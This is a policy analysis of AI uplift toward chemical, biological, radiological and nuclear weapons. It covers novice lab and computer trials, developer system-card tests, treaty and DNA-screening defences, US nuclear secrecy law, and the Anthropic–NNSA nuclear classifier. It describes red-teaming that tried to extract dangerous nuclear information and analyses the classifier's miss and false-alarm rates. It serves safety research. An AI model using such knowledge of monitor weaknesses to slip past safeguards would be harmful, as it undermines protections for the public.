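The best evidence on biology comes from trials in which people did laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They were randomly assigned to have either access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers, or only the internet. The tasks involved a harmless virus but together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI, then had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use.

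Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI may have helped with growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

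Too few people finished the sequence for the main comparison to show much. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 percent of the time. The trial would therefore probably have found no significant difference even if AI had helped a good deal.

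The researchers then combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes a slight disadvantage from using AI, but a threefold or larger gain looks unlikely for these AI models. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

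Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the idea that people learn laboratory skills better by watching someone than by reading instructions. But the models also made many mistakes, including giving wrong DNA sequences and materials. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later studied the participants' transcripts, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

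How much newer models could help depends partly on why the novices failed. A model that makes fewer mistakes could help them much more if they failed largely because the advice was wrong, but it would change little if they mainly lacked hands-on skill. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since later models and better tools may do more.

A smaller trial at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, provides weak evidence of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes ten employees with no laboratory experience who tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. With groups this small, a difference at least that large in AI's favour would occur about a quarter of the time even if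 AI had no effect. After a second attempt, four of the five AI users had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the other group, but its account of the attempts adds up to two.

The researchers also helped anyone who got stuck, so the trial is a poor measure of what people can do alone, but it did show some practical problems with using AI. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio kept telling people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. Using o1 seemed to solve that problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

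### Large gains at a computer

AI helps novices much more at answering questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Access to several AI models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper's "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4.

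On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard practical questions about work with viruses, novices with AI scored 28 percent, novices without it 5 percent, and experts without it 22 percent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so the novices were probably not using them as well as they could have. Almost 90 percent of the AI users showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

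On one of the eight sets of problems, AI users did no better than the others (53 percent against 58 percent). The researchers had given everybody the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect this removed most of the advantage because participants no longer had to find the information, only understand it. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less certain. If the researchers' explanation is right, AI helped in these tasks mainly by finding and selecting information.

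These results differ partly because the studies tested different tasks. Zhang and colleagues asked separate questions, and getting three times as many right is a clear gain. Gupta and colleagues asked for a whole plan, which fails if any one stage is bad enough, and Hong and colleagues asked people to do the work. In biology, the measured gain shrinks as the task gets closer to making something. That is reassuring about the novices and models of 2025, but it doesn't show that the gain on practical work will stay smaller.

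All three trials also left out some of the people who might gain most from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, but Gupta and colleagues excluded anyone with a relevant degree. A chemist moving into microbiology could not have joined their biological group if the researchers had considered chemistry a related field, and would not have been a typical novice anyway. The review also notes that "agentic scaffolding", software that lets a model plan and use other tools, can make the model more capable.

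### What developers test before a release

Developers can't run an eight-week laboratory trial for every model, so they rely mostly on automated tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model on July 24, describes five automated tests for biological risk. Anthropic did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. It monitors the model's use for chemical risks and blocks requests for the most serious chemical weapons content that has no legitimate use.

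Opus 5 scored 59 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than double the scores of both Zhang's AI-assisted novices and the experts. It scored 0.80 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. It scored below the lowest level of concern on a test related to DNA order screening. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons, but says it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model has passed it.

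The evidence on CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, is harder to interpret. Anthropic and the company Dyno Therapeutics tested whether models could design and assess genetic sequences, and compared them on one task with 57 skilled people. Opus 5's average score was higher than the scores of at least three-quarters of those people. Anthropic still decided that the model had not reached CB-2, partly because it was weaker than another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, in a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours and a notional campaign budget of $10,000 to design 30 proteins for a harmless purpose. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work.

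The comparison is between one attempt by Mythos 5 and two by an early version of Opus 5. Such a small sample can reveal a particular weakness in Opus 5 but not how often it would appear. The argument also depends on Mythos 5 being below CB-2, which Anthropic called "a much less clear judgment" in June than for earlier models. Anthropic added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

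Anthropic had not asked experts to probe Opus 5 for biological risks either, or run uplift trials, because it judged the model no more dangerous than Mythos 5. The imbalance between chemical and biological testing is clearer in Anthropic's earlier work on its most capable models. The card for Claude Mythos Preview has about one page on chemical risk and nine on biological risk, including two uplift trials. In the trial about a catastrophic biological scenario, no participant produced a plan that experts considered both much improved by the model and credible to carry out, according to *CB Threat Models*.

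The same difficulty arose with Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that it probably falls short of CB-2, but objected that the decision relied heavily on the opinions of a few specialists, possibly fewer than ten, of whom only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. They were also concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risks, though it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other dangers.

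The three specialists may have been excellent, but if one of them had missed something, only two others could have noticed it. The answer matters most for models like Mythos 5.1, because a skilled chemist could gain more from it than a novice would.

OpenAI's latest tests also concentrate on biology. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, reports that the card has 16 pages on biological capabilities, including several tests he had not seen before. In one, GPT-6.2 had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it had to invent new methods for computational biology, and in a third, it ran a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. These tests measure whether a model can do research, so they are more relevant to someone developing a new weapon than to a novice copying an old one.

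### What unequal testing does to comparisons

Before their own trial, Gupta and colleagues listed ten studies of uplift with human participants. Nine were wholly or mainly about biology, and the tenth, a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, covered several domains. None was about chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons alone. Results from the biology studies varied widely. RAND compared 15 teams and found no significant difference between those with and without AI, and OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most mild uplift. In 2025, Anthropic's trials found uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, with only 8 to 10 people in each group.

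A clean test record means less in a field that has had little testing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance that a model gives dangerous help in biology, and the same chance in chemistry. Careful expert testing in biology would catch such help 90 percent of the time, but a few incidental questions about chemistry would catch it only 20 percent of the time. If testers find nothing in either field, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 2 percent in biology (0.02 divided by 0.82), but only to about 17 percent in chemistry (0.16 divided by 0.96). A developer's report of "no concerns found" in both fields would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety in chemistry.

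Heavy testing can also make biological risk look greater than it is. If a harmless model has a 5 percent chance of failing each test by accident, and the results are independent, it will fail at least one of 20 tests about 64 percent of the time. In a field with a single test, the chance of a false alarm would be only 5 percent. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this by making their statistical test stricter, but developers who check many separate scores for any that look worrying often make no such correction.

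It makes sense to test biology most, because a contagious disease could do far more harm than a chemical agent, so an hour of an expert's time is probably more useful there. But if a developer runs more biology tests for that reason, the larger number of alarming biology results isn't separate evidence that AI adds most in biology.

Tests specific to chemistry are starting to appear. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. Scale AI developed it with a US government testing centre and released it in October 2026. About 30 leading models got roughly half of the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous, and their willingness to answer did not depend on the balance of risk and benefit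 in the way the researchers had expected.

DualChem measures what models know, so it can't show whether a person with a model does better than a person with a search engine. A high score may not mean that a model helps people, since in the chemical part of Gupta's trial experts rated the instruction highly but the plans hardly improved. A matching trial with people would be much more expensive.

Most of the new money is going to biology. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the lab runs a trial like Hong and colleagues' with newer models and more people, it could settle much of the disagreement about novices in biology. It would also widen the gap in evidence between biology and the other three domains. A small share of the same budget would pay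 for a second trial, modeled on Gupta and colleagues', with the same eligibility rules and equally demanding goals in every domain, and a criterion for uplift that could detect a rise from 1 percent to 7 percent.

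## Defences outside the AI model

The trials measured how much AI adds to what people know and can do. An attacker with that knowledge still has to get the material and evade the police, and AI companies control neither obstacle. These obstacles differ greatly among the four domains, and one important chemical defence in the United States lapsed in 2023.

### Knowledge, material and detection

A simple model treats an attack as three hurdles and multiplies the chances of clearing each one:

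chance of success = chance of having the knowledge × chance of getting the material × chance of escaping detection

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI raises an attacker's chance of having the necessary knowledge from 0.05 to 0.5, and that the attacker always escapes detection. If the chance of getting the necessary material is 0.01, the overall chance of success rises from 0.0005 to 0.005, an increase of 0.0045. If the chance of getting the material is 0.5, the chance of success rises from 0.025 to 0.25, an increase of 0.225. AI makes success ten times as likely in both cases, but the absolute increase is 50 times larger where the material is easier to get. If the police stopped half of all attackers, both increases would halve.

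If refusing removed all of AI's contribution, it would therefore prevent 50 times as many successful attacks per attempt in the second case. It would prevent the same number of deaths per attempt in both cases only if an attack in the first case killed 50 times as many people.

### The chemical treaty and its inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member countries and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members had to declare any chemical weapons they held and destroy them under inspection. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying the last stockpile that any member had declared.

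The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals of concern, including precursors (the ingredients for making an agent), into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons agents and close precursors with few peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. Members declare the plants that handle these chemicals above certain amounts, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit to check the declarations. Each member must also make chemical weapons work a crime under its own law, which Japan had not specifically done when Aum Shinrikyo was making sarin.

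Inspections and export checks depend largely on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals, which take time to update. In March 2018, a nerve agent from the Novichok family poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Novichok agents were not on the schedules until a change took effect in June 2020. If AI speeds up the design of new agents, the schedules will fall further behind, although attackers have so far shown little interest in new agents.

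Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member country, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. Routine inspections mostly cover sites that governments themselves have declared.

Export controls are a separate layer of defence. In 1985, after Iraq bought ingredients for chemical weapons from foreign companies, several exporting countries formed the Australia Group. Its members agree on common lists of chemicals, equipment and pathogens that need an export licence. As in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, each member enforces the controls itself.

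### The lapse in US plant security

OPCW inspectors check whether a plant is making weapons, but not whether its security would stop an intruder or a dishonest employee. In the US, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme covered that security. It began in 2007 and applied to about 3,300 high-risk facilities, according to Chemistry World. Companies had to report their holdings of listed chemicals, follow a security plan and accept inspections, and they could check staff against the government's terrorist watchlist.

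In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, as Axios reported in *So long CFATS for now* (2023). The programme's legal authority expired on July 28. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran it, now offers only voluntary help. The agency says in *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* that it can no longer inspect plants or make them carry out their security plans.

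Four months after the chemical plant security programme lapsed, CISA estimated that 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals and that 36,000 employees had not been vetted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Warns Congress on Chemical Industry Terror Attacks*. If that rate of about 9,000 people a month had continued, the number of unvetted employees would have passed 350,000 by November 2026, when CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* reported that the programme was still lapsed. GAO recommended that CISA at least set up voluntary vetting. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, did not agree, although CISA itself had said the lack of vetting was a gap that posed significant risks.

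The lapse weakens the case for relying on outside defences in chemistry, but it would still do little to prevent another disaster like Bhopal if AI models refused more chemistry questions. The lapse does make an AI model's help more dangerous in attacks that use stolen ingredients, because a thief would still need to know what to do with them.

### A biological treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectorate, only a support office of a few people in Geneva. Members are supposed to report yearly on their laboratories and outbreaks, but many don't. Negotiators worked for years on an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose companies' secrets. In 2022, members set up a new working group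 to consider ways to strengthen the treaty, including verification.

Biology would be harder to inspect than nuclear sites even if all the members agreed to inspections. The IAEA can weigh a country's plutonium and ask where a missing 8 kilograms went. Bacteria multiply, so counting a laboratory's vials may not reveal whether someone has taken a sample. Vaccine makers and weapon makers also use the same equipment.

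The Soviet Union was a founding member of the Biological Weapons Convention, and anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk four years after the treaty took effect. American officials suspected a weapons facility, but the treaty provided no inspectors to check. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and that remained the official explanation until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member to outlaw nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work by terrorists and other non-state groups, and to control the related materials. A committee monitors how governments carry this out, but it relies mostly on their own reports.

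### Screening orders for DNA

Ordering synthetic DNA is one of the few stages at which someone can check a biological material before it is made. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and responsible suppliers compare each order with known dangerous sequences and investigate the customer if something matches. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues for this screening because even a pathogen designed with AI has to be physically made. Screening reduces the chance that a customer gets dangerous material, whichever AI model they used.

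Nucleic acid screening was voluntary in the United States for more than a decade. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the rules from government guidance in 2010, through industry standards, to the framework of April 2024, a requirement attached to federal research funding. In May 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) complained that nobody outside the administration could tell whether they had.

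The replacement came on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security organisation, describes a stricter system:

- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the desktop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
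- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test the screening systems, where the old framework relied on suppliers vouching for themselves.
- A violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years, and it can count against the whole institution.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money it needs in time. NTI notes that the policy is enforced only through federal funding, so it does not bind privately funded laboratories or companies, and that a later president could change it.

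A statute would last longer and reach further. California enacted AB 1864 on September 30 (CalMatters, *AB 1864*, 2026). According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), the bill as of June required manufacturers of desktop gene synthesis machines to follow the 2024 federal framework, which the federal government has since replaced. In Congress, Senators Cotton and Klobuchar have introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. Gammack, who runs a DNA company, supports the Senate bill in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, arguing that firms that skip screening can win orders from firms that pay for it, and that one careless supplier can undo the other firms' screening.

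In an open letter of June 3, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in asking Congress for mandatory DNA screening. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* quotes their warning that knowledge barriers may "meaningfully erode". Screening would place little burden on the AI companies, because DNA suppliers would have to do it, but the warning is an unusual admission from companies that sell the knowledge. The request also fits the model, in which a rise in the first factor has to be offset by a reduction in the second.

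American rules cover only part of the market. China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but less so for suppliers that sell mainly at home.

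### Treatment, vaccines and time

Some defences reduce deaths after an attack. Nerve agent antidotes have to reach victims quickly, so the United States keeps supplies at hospitals and other sites around the country. Anthrax can be countered with antibiotics and a vaccine, both of which were used at Sverdlovsk.

A new contagious disease is harder to treat in time. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccines that December. That was very fast for a vaccine, but the pandemic had already caused millions of excess deaths. CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to cut vaccine development to 100 days.

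Even that may be slow. If an outbreak starts with 100 cases and the number of new cases doubles every week, there will be about 1.6 million new cases a week after 14 weeks. If early detection and isolation slow the doubling to once every four weeks, there will be about 1,100. A vaccine's usefulness therefore depends heavily on surveillance, which includes hospital reports, laboratory sequencing and tests of waste water. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 also quotes, calls DNA screening one measure among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

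### The four domains side by side

| Domain | Legal force | Inspection | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Binding treaty with 193 members; export controls by agreement | OPCW inspects declared plants; no federal anti-terrorism inspections of US plants since July 2023 | Nearly all countries; stronger on weapons production than on plant security |
| Biological | Binding treaty; US screening rule tied to federal funding, in full force from October 2027 | None under the treaty; NIST will test US screening systems | Nearly all countries under the treaty; screening uneven between countries and optional for most private US buyers |
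| Radiological | National licensing laws; IAEA source categories are guidance | National regulators | Strictest for the most dangerous sources |
| Nuclear | Binding treaty, with inspection agreements | IAEA inspects civilian sites | Nearly all countries, but not military stocks |

Biology has the weakest formal inspection of the four domains, and a single failure there could do the most harm. Chemical and nuclear controls are much stronger, but they were designed for monitoring governments and large plants, and are less useful against a small group that needs only a small amount of a common chemical.

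### How far strong defences justify lighter precaution

The argument for lighter AI precaution in a well-defended domain is sound as arithmetic, but only while the defences hold.

Multiplying the three chances assumes that the hurdles are independent. Suppose two defences each stop 90 percent of attackers. If they are independent, 1 percent of attackers get past both. But if a common cause, such as a budget cut or a civil war, disables both of them 5 percent of the time, about 6 percent get through on average (0.05 plus 0.95 × 0.01). Most of the danger then comes from the rare periods when both defences are disabled, which is when a developer is least likely to have up-to-date information about them.

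Defences also weaken through neglect. CFATS expired within weeks of receiving near-unanimous support in the House, and federal DNA screening went 18 months without a replacement. Neither change was related to how dangerous the materials were. A frontier safety framework that relied on either defence would have become outdated without any action by the company.

AI can help an attacker past the first hurdle and also weaken another layer of defence. In the example with scarce material, suppose the model also raises the chance of getting the material from 0.01 to 0.03. The overall chance of success rises by 0.0145 to 0.015, and that gain is more than three times the 0.0045 that came from knowledge alone. This is already a concern in biology. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA screening, concedes in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that screening may one day prove less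 robust than it had hoped, and Gammack expects AI to make current methods less effective. AI may also improve screening, and Sentinel is funding work on that, so the net effect is uncertain.

Defences outside the model have failed most clearly against states. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after the Ghouta attack, and handed over its declared stockpile. OPCW investigators later concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, which the Syrian government denied. A government that controls its own police and customs officers faces almost no barrier from either, so two of the three factors are close to 1. But this supports refusing chemistry questions less than it seems to, since Syria already had chemists who could make sarin and AI had little knowledge to add. Refusal matters more for a government that wants chemical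 weapons and has the plants to make them but lacks the expertise.

These objections weaken the argument most in biology, where the layers of defence are newest, least complete and most exposed to AI. They weaken it less for small groups seeking nuclear weapons, because the protection of fissile material would have to fail badly before a chatbot's advice mattered. Chemistry falls in between. The treaty is a good reason to demand more evidence before restricting chemistry answers, but the state of American plant security is a reason to revisit the question from time to time.

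A developer could name in its framework the outside defences it relies on, and review its thresholds when one of them lapses. OpenAI already cites one such defence, the scarcity of fissile material, in explaining why it has no nuclear threshold. But its condition for strengthening its nuclear safeguards concerns what the model can do, so a country losing track of its uranium would not trigger it.

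## Secrecy law on nuclear information and AI safeguards

Most defences outside an AI model keep materials from attackers or help the police find the attackers. The United States also has a law that restricts knowledge about nuclear weapons, whoever produces it, but it has no such law for chemistry or biology. The nuclear law might apply to what an AI model writes, and it limits how much a developer can find out about its own model.

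### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls the information it protects Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the term covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except information the government has declassified. The department's booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data* explains that Congress took these extraordinary measures to slow the spread of weapons that people saw as uniquely destructive.

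Most information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, as Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?*, even if somebody works it out without seeing a secret document. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. Anyone who discloses Restricted Data with "reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States, or to give a foreign country an advantage, can face a fine or prison. The government can also ask a court to block a disclosure in advance.

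Nuclear secrecy law was written to cover nuclear explosives and the material in them. It applies much less clearly to a dirty bomb made with caesium from a hospital, so any protection it gives against nuclear weapons may not extend to radiological ones.

### The Progressive case

In early 1979 the writer Howard Morland, who had no security clearance, used interviews and public sources to write an article for the magazine *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them, but the editors decided to publish it unchanged, and the government went to court. The magazine conceded that press freedom has limits but argued that the article would not cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

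Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication of the article on March 9 and extended the ban later that month. In his ruling, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), he accepted that some of the information was public but found ideas in the article that he could not find anywhere else. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it would let an amateur make one, because that takes a large industry and a team of scientists. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", he wrote. AI could also help a state avoid dead ends and get a weapon sooner.

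Warren also reasoned that wrongly banning the article would infringe the freedom of the press, an error a later court could correct, while wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear war. This is a reasonable argument for acting on weak evidence, but he didn't estimate how likely the article was to lead to war.

No higher court ruled on Warren's decision. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper published a letter in which another amateur described what he had deduced about the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped its case. The appeals court dismissed the appeal on October 1, according to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), and the magazine published Morland's article in November. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion is still a precedent for decisions about secrecy, while Zhang and Henderson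 note that it does not bind other courts. The courts have not settled whether the government can lawfully suppress nuclear information that a private person, or an AI model, has put together from public sources.

The case may have revealed a secret. In April 1979, scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained that the government's statements in court had in effect confirmed that Morland was broadly right. Anyone who tests what an AI model knows about nuclear weapons has the same difficulty, because marking an answer as correct discloses that it is right.

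### Britain, and the lack of a similar law for biology and chemistry

Britain's rule is narrower. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes it a crime to share, without permission, information that the person sharing it knows describes an atomic energy plant or the processes used in one. The offence does not cover repeating information that has already lawfully become public. The Official Secrets Act of 1989 mainly restricts officials, government contractors and people who receive leaks from them. A writer in Britain today who assembled a weapon design from public sources would probably be in a stronger legal position than Morland was, though other laws, such as those against helping terrorists, might still apply.

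In his ruling, Warren mentions a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that genetic engineering might one day produce information too dangerous to publish. Congress has not passed an equivalent of the Restricted Data rule for biology or chemistry. The government can classify its own research in these fields, but it influences university researchers mainly through conditions on their funding, such as required reviews of experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Export rules restrict sending some technical knowledge abroad, but they largely exempt published research.

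A dispute over bird flu research in 2011 and 2012 showed how weak the controls on publishing biological research are. Two teams had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread between ferrets, and a US advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out important details. The board had no power to stop publication. It changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in 2012. The Dutch government required one of the teams to get an export licence before publishing.

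A physicist who publishes a hydrogen bomb design may commit a crime, but publishing a dangerous finding about a contagious disease usually breaks no secrecy law. The same difference probably applies to an AI model's answers. Restrictions on what a model may write about biology depend much more on the developer's own policy.

### What a developer can't test for itself

To test whether its model gives dangerous help, a developer needs to know which answers are right. For biology, it can hire virologists to write the questions and grade the answers. But many of the answers about nuclear weapons design are classified, and people with security clearances cannot share them with a company whose staff lack clearance.

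When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it said that it had used no classified information in its nuclear tests, which limited its ability to assess some steps in making a weapon. An outside nuclear engineer at MIT wrote the questions, and the released version of o1 scored 70 percent on one of the tests. OpenAI concluded that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop nuclear or radiological weapons, but said that a full assessment would require the Department of Energy's involvement. A high score on questions based on public information shows that a model knows published physics, but not whether it can work out what is unpublished.

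This is partly why nuclear weapons are only a research category in OpenAI's main framework. OpenAI says it would work out any stronger nuclear safeguards with the government, and that they would account for "the complexity of classified information handling". That is sensible, but it means OpenAI would need the government's help both to discover that a model was dangerous and to make it safe.

A model could also produce Restricted Data by itself, by combining public facts as Morland did. Zhang and Henderson think a developer would then have a high chance of being liable. They suggest that a court could treat a company's public warnings about nuclear risks as proof that it had "reason to believe" its model's output would do harm. They are probably too confident, since no appeals court reviewed their main precedent, Warren's ruling, and officials had already told the defendants in that case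 that the article contained secrets. But if a court accepted the argument, companies would have a reason to test less and to say less about what they found.

The legal risk may depend on how the developer releases the model. Zhang and Henderson argue that if a developer can filter what its model tells users, only the dangerous answers might count as secret. If it publishes weights from which users could extract nuclear secrets, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data, and the developer could not take them back. Zhang and Henderson want the government to say at what point a model raises this problem. They worry especially about smaller developers, which lack the informal contacts with officials that large companies have.

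The Atomic Energy Act could also complicate state laws that treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alike. Zhang and Henderson argue that federal law may already leave states no power over nuclear information. A court could therefore strike down the nuclear part of such a law and leave the biological part in force.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, in April 2024. NNSA staff tried to get dangerous nuclear information from Claude models in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on the tests that November. In October 2024, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

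After a year of this testing, Anthropic and NNSA developed a classifier that labels conversations about nuclear subjects as harmless or concerning. *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025) dates the announcement to August 2025. According to Anthropic, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with people without clearance, and Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic then generated test prompts based on examples from NNSA, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. They repeated this process to improve the classifier. Anthropic generated more than 300 test prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and used them instead of real conversations to protect its users' privacy.

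The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were concerning, because all the errors (3.8 percent of the total) came from missing 5.2 percent of that group. Only about 80 of the 300 prompts would then have been harmless, and zero false alarms among 80 prompts is still consistent with a true false alarm rate of up to about 3.6 percent.

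That uncertainty matters because nearly all real conversations are harmless. The table compares the test with a hypothetical sample of one million conversations, 100 of them concerning, and assumes a 1 percent false alarm rate.

| | Test, assuming 300 prompts | Invented real use |
|---|---|---|
| Concerning conversations | About 219 | 100 |
| Caught by the classifier | About 208 | About 95 |
| Harmless conversations | About 81 | 999,900 |
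| Wrongly flagged | 0 | About 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 100% | About 1% |

Anthropic got false alarms when it used the classifier on a portion of real conversations. During a period of conflict in the Middle East, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which looks at several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. A second check like this could make the classifier much more useful. In the invented example, a check that cleared 99 percent of the false alarms and kept all the correct flags would leave about half of the remaining flags correct.

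Anthropic's best evidence from real use is that the classifier caught deliberately dangerous prompts from the company's own testers, who did not know it was running. But obviously dangerous prompts are easier to catch than narrow technical questions from an engineer working for a state. The test prompts are also limited evidence, because they and the classifier both came from NNSA's guidance. They measured how well the classifier had learned NNSA's list of warning signs, but not whether the list included every important one. NNSA may have had to leave some out because they were secret.

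### Later arrangements

Anthropic offered to share its method with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, which now has a group working on AI and nuclear risks. According to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the group publishes material only after experts have reviewed it, because publishing could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it.

The nuclear laboratories have also become customers of the AI companies. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI would give about 15,000 scientists access to its models and install one on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. In 2026 NNSA approved its first cloud computing system for Restricted Data, set up with Amazon, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. NNSA announced it as support for a government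 science programme. Such a system could also let cleared staff compare a commercial model's answers with classified ones, although FedScoop reports no such plan.

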